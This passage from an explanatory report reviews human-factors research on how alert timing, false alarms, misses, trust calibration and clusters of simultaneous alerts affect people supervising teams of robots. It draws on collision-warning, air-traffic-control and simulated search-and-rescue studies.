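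The analysis covered 186 people recruited online. Each watched three videos, which together covered all three problems and all three types of message. The basic message was "I could not complete my task." The reactive message named the step and the action that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick a screw because it could not detect one. The proactive message gave the cause and then the step the robot would not be able to complete.

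| | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (1 to 7)** | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| **Correct diagnosis, bin empty** | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| **Correct diagnosis, bin moved** | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| **Correct diagnosis, caddy out of reach** | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| **Message came at an appropriate time (1 to 7)** | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

Participants trusted the robot most when its messages were proactive, and the differences between all three versions were statistically significant. The gap between the proactive and reactive versions was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also rated the proactive robot as more intelligent, and 127 of the 186 preferred its explanations.

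However, the proactive message not only came earlier than the reactive one but also gave the cause. Giving the cause could by itself explain the better diagnoses. When the bin was empty, 52% of people who heard the reactive message decided that the robot had failed to detect screws that were there. That was a sensible interpretation, since the message said only that the robot couldn't detect a screw. A late message saying that the bin was empty might have corrected the mistake just as well.

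The content of the messages may have affected how participants rated their timing. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point in the task, but participants rated the reactive message's timing as more appropriate. Their ratings did not differ significantly on a second question, about whether the robot should have explained sooner. To separate the effects of content and timing, LeMasurier and colleagues would have needed a late message that gave the cause and an early one that didn't.

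The participants also made no supervisory decisions. They watched one robot at a time and couldn't refill the bin or move the caddy. They liked the early, informative messages and understood them better, but the study couldn't test whether those messages would have prevented more failures.

One participant thought some delay was reasonable if the robot was trying to fix the problem itself. The robot could try the screw-detection step up to three times, and a success on any attempt would make an alert unnecessary. But if each attempt takes 15 seconds, three failed attempts use up 45 seconds of lead time that the supervisor might have needed.

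### More time to act, and more time to forget

Gartenberg and colleagues' second drone experiment also shows how people use extra lead time. Both groups saw the same flashing hazard, one about 41 seconds ahead and the other about 27, so the alert's content can't explain any difference between them.

Participants with the earlier alerts used some of the extra time to do other things. On average, they looked at a flagged problem and then turned to something else 12 times, compared with five times in the group with later alerts. They took almost two seconds longer to act after looking at the alert. Both groups dealt with about 94% of the problems they had looked at.

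The lead-time budget helps explain why the earlier alerts didn't clearly reduce damage. If people needed about ten seconds to notice and act, 27 and 41 seconds were both usually enough. Extra time mostly lets people postpone the problem, which is useful but becomes harmful if they forget it.

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that later alerts may suit complex tasks that leave little memory to spare, while earlier alerts may suit simpler tasks where the main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. They also suggest using more than one alert. In the mine, the supervisor could get an alert at 10:02:35 and a reminder at 10:03:15 if robot 3 is still drifting and has no new order.

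The groups differed in more than timing, though. The later alerts came from the gaze-based model, so they tended to come when people were looking elsewhere. That alone could explain why people missed more of them. A better test would delay the alert by a fixed number of seconds, wherever the supervisor was looking.

### Early and late alarms in cars

Research on forward collision warnings, which sound when a car is in danger of hitting the vehicle ahead, comes closer to testing timing alone. *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms in a driving simulator. Drivers given early alarms responded sooner to an imminent collision than those given middle or late ones. *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005) attributes the improvement to drivers lifting their foot off the accelerator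 sooner. The early alarms seem to have helped drivers start responding sooner, but not to have made the response itself faster.

Early alarms don't help in every situation. In *The influence of alarm timing on braking response and driver trust*, Abe and Richardson (2005) found that early alarms at 30 mph made braking more timely and consistent when the car ahead slowed sharply, but were unlikely to help when it slowed gently, probably because drivers already had enough time. In *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008) cite research in which late warnings that left too little time to react led to more collisions than no warnings.

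The evidence on trust is mixed. In the experiment at 30 mph, drivers trusted early alarms more than late ones, however sharply the car ahead braked. A second experiment, at 40 to 70 mph, suggests why: drivers expect an alarm before they start to brake, and their trust falls substantially when it comes afterwards (Abe and Richardson, 2005, *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*). How promptly the alarm came affected their trust more than whether it improved their braking. Robot supervisors may react the same way to an alert about a robot they have already started to reroute.

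But Jamson and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to take an early warning for a false alarm, which made them less likely to use the system in future. Both findings could be right, because drivers in the 30 mph experiment faced imminent collisions and soon saw the reason for an early alarm. On an ordinary road, the car ahead may speed up or turn off, and the driver never finds out why the alarm sounded.

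One solution is to fit the timing to the person. Jamson and colleagues tested this with 45 drivers in a simulator, using a formula that is a lead-time budget measured in metres:

warning distance = v × T + v² / 2d − u² / 2d

Here v is the driver's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, T is the driver's reaction time, and d is the assumed braking rate of both cars, which the researchers set at 5 metres per second squared. The first term is how far the driver's car travels before the driver brakes. The other two are the braking distances of the driver's car and the car ahead. If v is 20 metres per second, u is 10, and T is 1.5 seconds, the warning sounds when the gap shrinks to 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 metres. If T is one second, it sounds at 50 metres.

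The standard system used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for every driver, while the adaptive one used each driver's own. Both systems improved safety. They reduced crash risk by similar amounts for aggressive drivers (thrill-seekers who followed the car ahead closely). These drivers preferred the adaptive warnings, which they found less irritating and stressful. The other drivers showed no preference.

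The researchers measured reaction time from when a driver released the accelerator to when they pressed the brake. This excludes the time needed to notice the danger and decide to respond, which early alarms seem to shorten. The omission would matter more for a robot supervisor, who may have to leave another task and work out what a different robot is doing, whereas a driver is usually already watching the road. A system that personalises its alerts would therefore need to consider what the supervisor is doing as well as how fast they usually react.

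Early alarms can also make people depend on them. Abe and Richardson (2006), in *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, tested how drivers respond to false and missing alarms. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to false alarms, and reacted late in a critical situation when the alarm failed to sound. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to false alarms, and a missing alarm did not affect their response.

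## Why do supervisors ignore some alerts and over-trust others?

Supervisors adjust how much they rely on an alert system based on its record, which can be sensible but can also go too far. They respond to alerts slowly or not at all after many false alarms, and they stop checking robots that have no alert after the system has gone a long time without missing a problem.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

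Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the most common definition, and *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses it. The agent can be a person, a robot or an alert system. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they either ask people to rate it or infer it from what people do.

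Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A supervisor complies by opening robot 3's camera when a warning sounds, and relies on the system by leaving robots 1, 2 and 4 alone because no warning has sounded. Trust affects both behaviours but doesn't determine them. A supervisor may doubt a warning but follow it because checking takes little time, or believe it but have no time to respond.

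False alarms and misses give a supervisor reason to change different behaviours. Suppose two systems each check for stuck robots 100 times, and a robot really is stuck on 20 of those occasions. Both systems are right 90 times out of 100:

| | System prone to false alarms | System prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alerts** | 20 | 10 |
| **False alarms** | 10 | 0 |
| **Misses** | 0 | 10 |
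| **Correct silences** | 70 | 80 |
| **Share of alerts that are correct** | 20 / 30 = 67% | 10 / 10 = 100% |
| **Share of silences that are correct** | 70 / 70 = 100% | 80 / 90 = 89% |

With the first system, the supervisor should check each alert before acting on it but can safely ignore robots without one. With the second, the supervisor should act on every alert at once and keep checking the other robots. If supervisors did this perfectly, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

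### False alarms also reduce reliance

People don't separate compliance and reliance so neatly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a box, and pressed a key when the reading on a gauge left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and the range changed every 30 seconds, so monitoring the gauge took some mental arithmetic.

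Each student completed 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid, while the other three had a computer voice that announced failures. For one of these three groups, the aid was perfect. For another, it caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. For the last, it caught eight failures, missed 32 and gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was correct.

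The table shows the average response time to failures the aid announced and a standard measure of how well people distinguished failures from normal readings (higher is better). For the group without an aid, the response time comes from the corresponding trials.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response time** | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| **Telling failures from normal readings** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

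As expected, students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid, but their joystick control was worse because they had to keep watching the gauge. They caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, and students with that aid did worse on the gauge than students with no aid at all. But their joystick control also suffered before any alert had sounded, when they had no need to look at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses, although that difference could be due to chance. The groups with a perfect aid or none had averages of about 100 and 130. (The report describes the perfect aid as slightly better than none but gives it the larger error, so it has probably swapped the two figures.)

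Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. They suggest that false alarms may convince people that the whole system is bad, because people notice a false alarm immediately but can overlook a miss. They also suggest that the many extra alerts may themselves have been disruptive.

A third possibility is that the students looked at the gauge early because they expected an alert. The aid with false alarms gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students took longer to respond once the alert came. But the students could have looked early and still double-checked afterwards, so the experiment doesn't rule it out.

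Studies with fewer errors make it less likely that preparation is the whole explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with aids that were also 60% reliable. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew these people's attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, although such studies typically included only two or three errors of one kind. Having so few errors also weakened the statistical evidence. Together, the experiments make it likely that false alarms can reduce reliance, but they don't show by how much.

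The students whose aid gave false alarms also show that a person can distrust an alert and still be misled by it. They were slow to accept correct alerts, yet they reported a failure in 35% of the trials with a false alarm, compared with only 8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong and the aid was silent. They knew about the false alarms and had good reason to check, but the alerts still influenced how they read a difficult gauge.

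### Unreliable help with a team of robots

A supervisor of several robots usually has more to do than the students did, and the aid may advise on plans as well as detect faults. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had people manage four simulated ground robots with RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated the robots and could reroute them as conditions changed. Its recommendations were prone to either false alarms or misses, and were 60% or 90% reliable.

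The type of error affected target finding, route editing and situation awareness, all of which depend on looking around the display. The paper's abstract doesn't give the direction of these effects, so the results can't confirm that false alarms are worse than misses for robot teams. They do suggest that an aid's overall reliability isn't enough to predict how it will affect a supervisor.

Performance also depended on the person. Participants with better spatial ability were better at finding targets and editing routes. Attentional control, the ability to focus and to switch focus when necessary, affected how well people handled all their tasks together. The effect was clearest for communication and gauge monitoring, which were secondary to managing the robots. An unreliable aid gives the supervisor more to check, so someone who finds switching difficult may keep up with the robots but neglect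 the radio, a problem that a test would miss if it measured only robot management.

*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared alarms that were 90% and 50% reliable in a task where robots searched for objects. With the more reliable alarms, operators resolved more robot failures and turned to new problems sooner. Accuracy therefore matters in practice, whatever its effect on trust. But the comparison can't show whether operators with the less reliable alarms chose to ignore some of them or lost too much time checking them.

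### Three reasons for not responding

A log that shows an unanswered alert gives no reason for the silence. There are at least three possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Reason | What has happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned discount** | The supervisor has found that most alerts of this type are wrong | More accurate alerts |
| **Habituation** | The signal has become so familiar that it no longer attracts attention | Fewer repeats or a different signal |
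| **Lack of time** | The supervisor believes the alert but is busy with another robot | Less other work or an earlier alert |

Supervisors can be acting rationally when they learn from false alarms to take alerts less seriously. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* covers 315 conflict alerts that a system for West African airspace generated over 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller who dismissed every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time.

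However, a supervisor can give an alert less time without dismissing it. If a controller could check each of those alerts in ten seconds, checking all 315 would take less than an hour over 11 months, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one collision. If a similar share of warnings about briefly late robots were false, a supervisor could reasonably ignore them, because much less is at stake. It is irrational to give an alert less weight without considering what it is about, or to distrust a reliable alert because it sounds the same as an unreliable one.

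Supervisors can habituate to alerts even when every alert is correct. If a correct low-battery notice sounds every two minutes while a robot drives home, the supervisor may soon stop noticing it and then miss the same sound when it concerns another robot.

Supervisors can also ignore an alert because they lack time, regardless of how reliable it has been. A supervisor who is driving robot 1 out of a collapsing tunnel may believe a warning about robot 3 but decide to leave robot 3 alone, and that may be the best decision available.

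Alert fatigue includes learned discount and habituation, since both develop through exposure to many alerts. The term doesn't apply to a supervisor who fails to respond only because they are busy, although the log would look the same. Despite the name, even a rested supervisor at the start of a shift can show alert fatigue if the previous month's alerts were mostly useless.

An experiment could distinguish three reasons supervisors ignore alerts. If they respond more often when alerts become more accurate, while the number and sound of the alerts stay the same, they were discounting the alerts as unreliable. If a new sound alone restores the response, they had become habituated. If they respond more often when they have fewer other duties, they lacked time. In practice, a designer who adds alerts usually changes their accuracy, number and sound, and the supervisor's workload, all at once.

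### Does the boy who cried wolf work in air traffic control?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore true alerts, or respond to them late, because earlier alerts were false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) cite earlier research showing that false alarms caused this behaviour in health care and systems monitoring. They expected to find the same in air traffic control, where investigators had partly blamed the effect for some collisions.

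A fuller account of the radar study, in which controllers often acted before the alert, covered 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across centres, which made it possible to check whether controllers responded less where false alerts were more common.

Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that the controllers responded more slowly. Ignoring a false alert is usually the right response. A researcher who counted only unanswered alerts would have concluded that there was a cry-wolf effect, and a manager might have retrained controllers who were doing their job well.

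Wickens and colleagues conclude that the alert software doesn't need substantial changes. This conclusion is reasonable for this system, but the study compared only five centres, which is too few to detect a small effect. The centres could also differ in traffic and working habits. Roughly half the alerts in the data were right, so the conclusion may not hold for systems where almost all alerts are false.

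Other figures from air traffic control depend heavily on what counts as an unwanted alert. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisance alerts, along with 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. They based the estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. This is a practical way to find alerts that controllers don't need, but it could also count a necessary alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

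The way controllers work helps explain the absence of a cry-wolf effect. They watch the same aircraft as the software, often see a conflict coming, and can check an alert with a glance at the radar. A false alert therefore wastes little of their time and gives them little reason to dismiss the next one without checking it. Wickens and colleagues found more reliance on the system when a conflict was hard to visualise, which fits this explanation. Surprisingly, they also found less compliance in those cases, so people don't always obey an alert just because it is hard to check.

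A robot supervisor may be closer to the students with the difficult gauge than to the controllers. If robot 3 is within radio range and its camera works, the supervisor can check a warning in seconds. If the robot is out of contact, the supervisor may have to send another robot to check. The same number of false alarms will then do more harm, because each takes longer to dismiss.

### What hospitals and security centres can and can't show

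Alert fatigue is a common complaint in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound alarms and prescribing software warns doctors about drugs. It is also common in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. In robot supervision, as in these settings, harmless events greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

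The rates at which people ignore alerts are much harder to transfer. A doctor who overrides a drug warning may have information about the patient that the software lacks, so the override may be correct. A nurse may leave an alarm to a colleague who is closer to the patient, but the mine has only one supervisor. A security analyst can often investigate an alert later using stored records, but a supervisor has to act before the robot reaches the mud.

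Robot supervisors also tend to get faster feedback than analysts, who may never find out whether an alert they closed was a real attack. If a robot gets stuck after an ignored warning, the supervisor will usually learn of it within minutes, at least if the robot is in contact. This should help the supervisor learn which alerts deserve attention, and it should also make a run of false alarms obvious very quickly.

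### When no alert means no check

Supervisors can also trust alerts too much. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in many applications of decision support. Researchers use "complacency" for monitoring a system less than its record and the stakes justify. Automation bias is the broader tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of one, without adequate checking.

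It isn't complacent to check less when a system is good. Take the cautious detector from the discussion of lead time, which catches 80% of problems when 1% of its checks involve a real one. In 10,000 checks, it is silent 9,821 times and misses 20 problems, so the chance that a silence hides a problem is 20 / 9,821, or about 0.2%. Suppose the supervisor needs five seconds to look at a robot without an alert. The look is worthwhile if

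chance of a missed problem × time saved by finding it > 5 seconds

With this detector, checking silent robots is worthwhile only if finding a missed problem saves more than 41 minutes. With the sensitive detector, which misses only five problems and is silent 9,410 times, it would have to save more than two and a half hours. A supervisor who never checks silent robots could therefore be using their time well if a missed problem causes only a short delay, but would be making a serious mistake if it could mean losing the robot or failing to reach a survivor.

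The calculation also treats all silences alike, but a supervisor shouldn't, because a missed problem is much more likely when a robot last reported ten minutes ago or is on ground new to the detector. Checking the robots that the system can't assess well would be more useful than checking every robot at random, which would mostly waste time.

A rare miss is harmful partly because the supervisor is out of practice. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment caught nearly all the failures their aid missed, but the aid missed four out of five and they knew it would. Their result is little evidence of how a supervisor would respond to a miss after six months in which the system caught every problem. The experiment also included an aid that never failed, so the researchers couldn't see what its users would have done if it had. The drivers who had become used to early collision alarms, and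 reacted late when one didn't sound, are closer to that supervisor's situation.

Improving an alert system usually reduces the number of misses, but it can make each remaining miss more harmful because the supervisor may stop looking for problems. Suppose a system misses ten problems a month and the supervisor finds eight of them, so two go undetected. If a better system misses only three but the supervisor has stopped looking, all three go undetected. A test of the software alone would show a 70% reduction in misses, even though more problems now go undetected. The better system may still be worth having, because it frees the supervisor for other work.

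### Can a system tell how much its supervisor trusts it?

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Someone who trusts the system too much may stop checking it, while someone who trusts it too little may waste time confirming correct alerts. Questionnaires can reveal a mismatch, but they interrupt the work.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate trust from eye movements. Participants watched a simulated map with up to ten aircraft and other targets, and accepted or rejected alerts about suspicious ones. They completed 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels, from 50% to 90%, and knew the level beforehand. They rated their trust after every six tasks.

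To fill in the gaps between questionnaires, the researchers used a simple model in which good and bad experiences add up:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each correct result from the system adds a fixed amount to α, and each mistake adds a different fixed amount to β. Suppose α is 7 and β is 3, so trust is 0.70. A correct result that adds 1 to α raises trust to 8/11, or 0.73, while a mistake that adds 2 to β lowers it to 7/12, or 0.58. Later, when α is 70 and β is 30, the same mistake lowers trust only from 0.70 to 0.69. With these invented amounts, the model reproduces two patterns that Wang and colleagues take from earlier research: mistakes change trust more than successes do, and trust becomes more stable with experience.

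The researchers scored trust and reliability from 0 to 100. They counted trust as calibrated if it was within 5% of reliability, so for a system that was right 70% of the time, calibrated trust was a score between 66.5 and 73.5. They then trained a computer model to recognise under-trust, calibrated trust and over-trust from eye movements. It identified 88% of the periods of under-trust but only 51% of the periods of over-trust, and it mistook most of the remaining over-trust periods for calibrated trust. The most useful signs were based on how long people spent moving their eyes around and how long they spent looking at one place. Wang and colleagues associate more scanning with under-trust.

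These results are preliminary. The analysis used data from only ten people, and the researchers say they split the data into training and test sets but not whether they tested the model on new people. The model was also weakest at detecting over-trust, which is the more dangerous error when a system occasionally misses a serious problem.

A more basic problem is that calibration is hard to define. A trust score of 70 on a questionnaire isn't equivalent to 70% reliability, even though both are out of 100. A single reliability figure also combines false alarms and misses. Both of Dixon and colleagues' imperfect aids were 60% reliable, but users had reason to doubt the alerts of one and the silences of the other. A supervisor whose overall trust matched an aid's reliability could therefore still check the wrong things. It would be more useful to measure whether people check alerts and silences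 about as often as the reliability of each warrants.

### What happens after a wrong prediction

People may lose trust in proactive signals especially easily because they act on them before they can see the outcome. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) tested this with an industrial robot arm that reached for one of six coloured squares. A second before the arm moved, a screen on the robot either showed a pair of eyes or an arrow indicating the square it was about to choose, or stayed blank. Participants had to select the right square on a tablet as quickly as possible, and a quick choice left them more time for a memory task.

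The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 42 people each time and 14 in each condition. Participants completed three blocks of trials. All the cues were correct except two in a row in the middle of the second block, when the eyes or arrow pointed to the wrong square.

Before the mistakes, people who saw the eyes chose the square sooner than people without cues, by up to 0.9 seconds in the first study and 0.7 seconds in the second. In the six trials after the mistakes, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People with either type of cue slowed down, apparently to see where the arm was going. Eye tracking supports this, since people looked at the arm longer after the mistakes.

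Trust fell too. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5 at the end of each block:

| | Block 1, no mistakes | Block 2, two wrong cues | Block 3, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eyes, first study** | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| **Eyes, second study** | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.36 |
| **Arrows, first study** | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| **Arrows, second study** | 3.96 | 3.14 | 3.93 |
| **No cues, first study** | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
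| **No cues, second study** | 3.64 | 3.79 | 3.64 |

Participants gave the low ratings in the second block after six more correct cues, so the loss of trust outlasted the mistakes. After another 12 correct cues, trust was no longer significantly below its earlier level. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch call this full restoration, but ratings for the eyes were still about 0.4 points lower, and with 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference that size. Speed recovered only partly.

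The slower responses may have been reasonable. After the two wrong cues, 18 of the 20 cues participants had seen were correct, but they couldn't know whether the fault would continue. Waiting for the arm took less than a second and protected them from another wrong answer. Someone supervising robots who stopped acting on warnings after two errors might lose much more, because waiting to see whether robot 3 gets stuck gives up the chance to prevent it.

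The cues predicted a normal movement by one robot, and every participant could see within seconds whether a prediction was right. The experiment therefore probably overstates how easily trust recovers. A supervisor who reroutes a robot after each warning never sees whether the warnings were correct, and so may have little evidence to rebuild trust.

### Do the usual remedies work?

When designers reduce the number of alerts, which ones they remove matters more than how many. Deleting repeats and alerts that need no action should reduce habituation at little risk. Raising the detector's threshold also removes false alarms, but causes more misses. Dixon and colleagues' results support raising it, since false alarms did more damage overall than the same number of misses. However, their students could compensate for misses by watching the gauge, which a supervisor can't do for a robot out of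 contact. For such a robot, an alert based on a forecast may be the only sign of trouble.

Experiments with robot teams also suggest that alerts shouldn't be cut indiscriminately. In Chien and colleagues' 2011 search-and-rescue experiment, operators who saw every alarm found failures and victims sooner. In their 2012 experiment, more frequent alerts contributed to better performance but increased workload. A supervisor may be better off with many useful alerts than with a few, as long as there is time to answer them.

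Telling people how reliable an alert is should help them respond appropriately, but it isn't enough. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew which errors to expect, but false alarms still left them worse off than they would have been with no aid. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment knew the system's reliability, yet their ratings still included periods of over-trust and under-trust. Neither experiment had a comparison group without this information, so the information may still have helped.

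The information would probably be more useful if it covered alerts and silences separately. "This system is 99% accurate" gives a supervisor almost no guidance. For the cautious detector, it would be better to say that about 45 in 100 warnings are correct and that about 2 in 1,000 robots without a warning have a problem. The supervisor can then see that every warning needs a check, while most robots without a warning don't need one.

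People also need to know what a signal means. In an earlier version of the robot-arm experiment, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch didn't tell participants that the cues predicted the arm's movement. Many participants didn't use the cues, and many didn't notice when the cues were wrong. In the 2026 studies, the researchers explained the cues, and participants used them more and chose faster. But the researchers also added a demonstration and made the cues clearer, so the explanation may not account for the whole change.

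Feedback after an event lets people correct their trust, provided the feedback is accurate. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study got feedback after every trial, which may help explain why they caught so many of the aid's misses, but it couldn't make a poor aid worth using. In a robot team, automatic feedback could do harm if it marked every prevented failure as a false alarm. When a supervisor reroutes robot 3 and no failure follows, the system should record the outcome as unknown or show the evidence that the mud was there.

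Training could address complacency by letting supervisors practise with an alert system that sometimes fails. Experiencing a miss in a safe simulation gives people a reason to check the robots that the system can't assess. But vigilance worsened joystick control among the students who expected misses, so training that only makes supervisors more suspicious could leave them less time for other tasks. They would need to practise choosing what to check. A useful exercise would include one robot that has been out of contact for ten minutes and another that reported ten seconds ago, and would score supervisors on checking the first and leaving the second alone.

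## What happens when many robots need attention at once?

When several robots need help at once, most of them have to wait. How long they wait depends on how many alerts arrive together and which robot the supervisor helps first. A supervisor who has plenty of time on average can still fall far behind when many alerts arrive within a few minutes.

### Why alerts come in clusters

Robots in the same place tend to have the same problems. If rain turns a tunnel floor to mud, every robot in the tunnel may get stuck. If a radio relay fails, all the robots beyond it stop reporting at the same time. Robots that run the same software share its faults, so a bad update can stop the whole team. One robot can also cause a problem for another, such as by blocking a passage that the other needs.

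Warnings about predicted failures can arrive together even when the failures themselves would be spread out over time. If one robot reports a flooded tunnel and the system simulates the mission again, the system may predict trouble for every robot with a route through that tunnel and send all the warnings within a second.

Calculations that treat the robots as independent underestimate how often a shared fault makes many of them need attention at once. Suppose each of six robots has a 1% chance of raising an alert in any given half-minute. If their problems were unrelated, all six would raise one together about once in a trillion half-minutes. A faulty relay shared by all six could make it happen every week.

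Experiments often leave out clusters of problems as well. Bahodi and colleagues, for example, spaced out the drifts in their game so that no queue would form. Their results therefore apply to problems that arrive one at a time.

### A queue of six robots

Suppose six robots raise an alert at the same moment and each needs 30 seconds of the supervisor's time. The first gets help immediately, the second waits 30 seconds, and the last waits 5 × 30 = 150 seconds. The average wait is 75 seconds. In general, if n robots need help together,

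average wait = handling time × (n − 1) / 2

With 12 robots, the average wait is 165 seconds, more than double the wait with six. A proactive alert can lose its value in such a queue. Even with six robots, if every alert gave two minutes' warning, the last robot would fail before the supervisor got to it.

An average alert rate hides the problem. If each of the six robots raises two alerts an hour, the supervisor has 12 alerts to handle, or six minutes of work. That is only 10% of the hour, far below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. But the wait depends on how those 12 alerts arrive:

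| Arrival of the 12 alerts | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| **One every five minutes** | None | None |
| **Independently, at random** | About 2 s | Rarely over 30 s |
| **In two clusters of six** | 75 s | 150 s |

The fan-out formula has the same problem because it uses a single average waiting time. A designer also needs to know how long the last robot waits in the largest cluster likely to occur.

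### Which robot should go first?

If all the robots need the same amount of help and lose the same amount by waiting, the order doesn't affect the average wait. The order matters when handling times differ. Suppose one robot needs 80 seconds of help and another needs 10. If the supervisor helps the 80-second robot first, the other waits 80 seconds, but in the reverse order the 80-second robot waits 10. The same reasoning applies to any two neighbours in a queue, so taking the shortest job first gives the lowest average wait.

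That rule ignores deadlines. In this invented example, three robots need help at the same moment, and each will be lost if the supervisor finishes too late:

| | Help needed | Deadline | Finished, shortest job first | Finished, earliest deadline first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 10 s | 120 s | 10 s | 90 s |
| **Robot 2** | 30 s | 130 s | 40 s | 120 s |
| **Robot 3** | 80 s | 90 s | 120 s (too late) | 80 s |

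Taking the shortest job first gives an average wait of 17 seconds but loses robot 3. Taking the job with the earliest deadline first saves all three robots but raises the average wait to 57 seconds.

However, helping robots in order of deadline can also fail when there isn't enough time to help them all. If robot 3 needed 100 seconds of help, nobody could save it. A supervisor who helped it first wouldn't finish helping robot 2 until 140 seconds, and would lose that robot too. The supervisor should abandon robot 3, but making that decision requires an estimate of handling time as well as a deadline.

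Robots can also differ in how much the team loses while they wait. If losses build up steadily, the supervisor can minimize them by dividing each robot's loss per second by its handling time and helping the robot with the highest result first. Suppose robot 4 needs 60 seconds of help and its failure has stopped three robots from searching, while robot 5 needs 30 seconds and has stopped only itself. If the supervisor helps robot 4 first, the team loses 60 seconds of robot time while robot 5 waits, compared with 3 × 30 = 90 seconds if robot 5 goes first.

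### Letting the system choose

A computer can do these calculations faster than a busy supervisor, so it might be better to let the computer choose the next robot. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in two simulated search-and-rescue experiments, described in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues).

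In the first experiment, a 2011 study of alarms by Chien and colleagues, thirty people each completed three 15-minute sessions with six robots. They had no alarms in one session and saw every alarm on a status panel in another. In the third, they saw one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, and the next appeared only after they had fixed the current problem or switched off the robot.

Participants responded to failures faster when they saw the full list of alarms than when they saw one at a time, even though all the failures were equally difficult and the order of repairs therefore shouldn't have mattered. They took a total of 933 seconds per session with the full list, 1,120 with one alarm at a time, and 1,210 without alarms. Only the difference between all alarms and none was clearly more than chance. With the full list, they also responded sooner when a victim came into a robot's view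 than in either of the other sessions. One alarm at a time was barely better than no alarms on that measure.

The second experiment gave the computer a better chance to help. Another 30 people supervised eight robots that could fail in four ways: a robot could get stuck, its camera image could freeze, its controls could lag by two or three seconds, or its position on the map could stop updating. In an earlier test with ten other people, map failures took longest to fix, while stuck robots and frozen cameras were quickest. Participants saw either all alarms at once, one at a time in order of arrival, or one at a time with the quickest repair first.

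| Average per session | All alarms | One at a time, quickest first | One at a time, order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures fixed** | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| **Victims seen by a camera but not marked** | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| **False marks on the map** | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim** | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

Putting the quickest repair first seems to have worked better than order of arrival, as the theory predicts, although the difference in failures fixed could just about be due to chance. But it didn't work better than letting people choose from a list. People found a similar number of victims in all three conditions.

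Participants found the full list more frustrating than seeing one alarm at a time, and they left more victims unmarked when using it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing robots may have taken attention away from the camera images, but the number of missed victims is hard to interpret. If participants found about as many victims in each condition but missed fewer with one alarm at a time, fewer victims must have come into view in that condition. The robots also travelled slightly less far with one alarm at a time, though the difference was not significant. Participants may therefore have missed fewer victims partly because there were fewer to notice.

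### Why didn't better guidance help?

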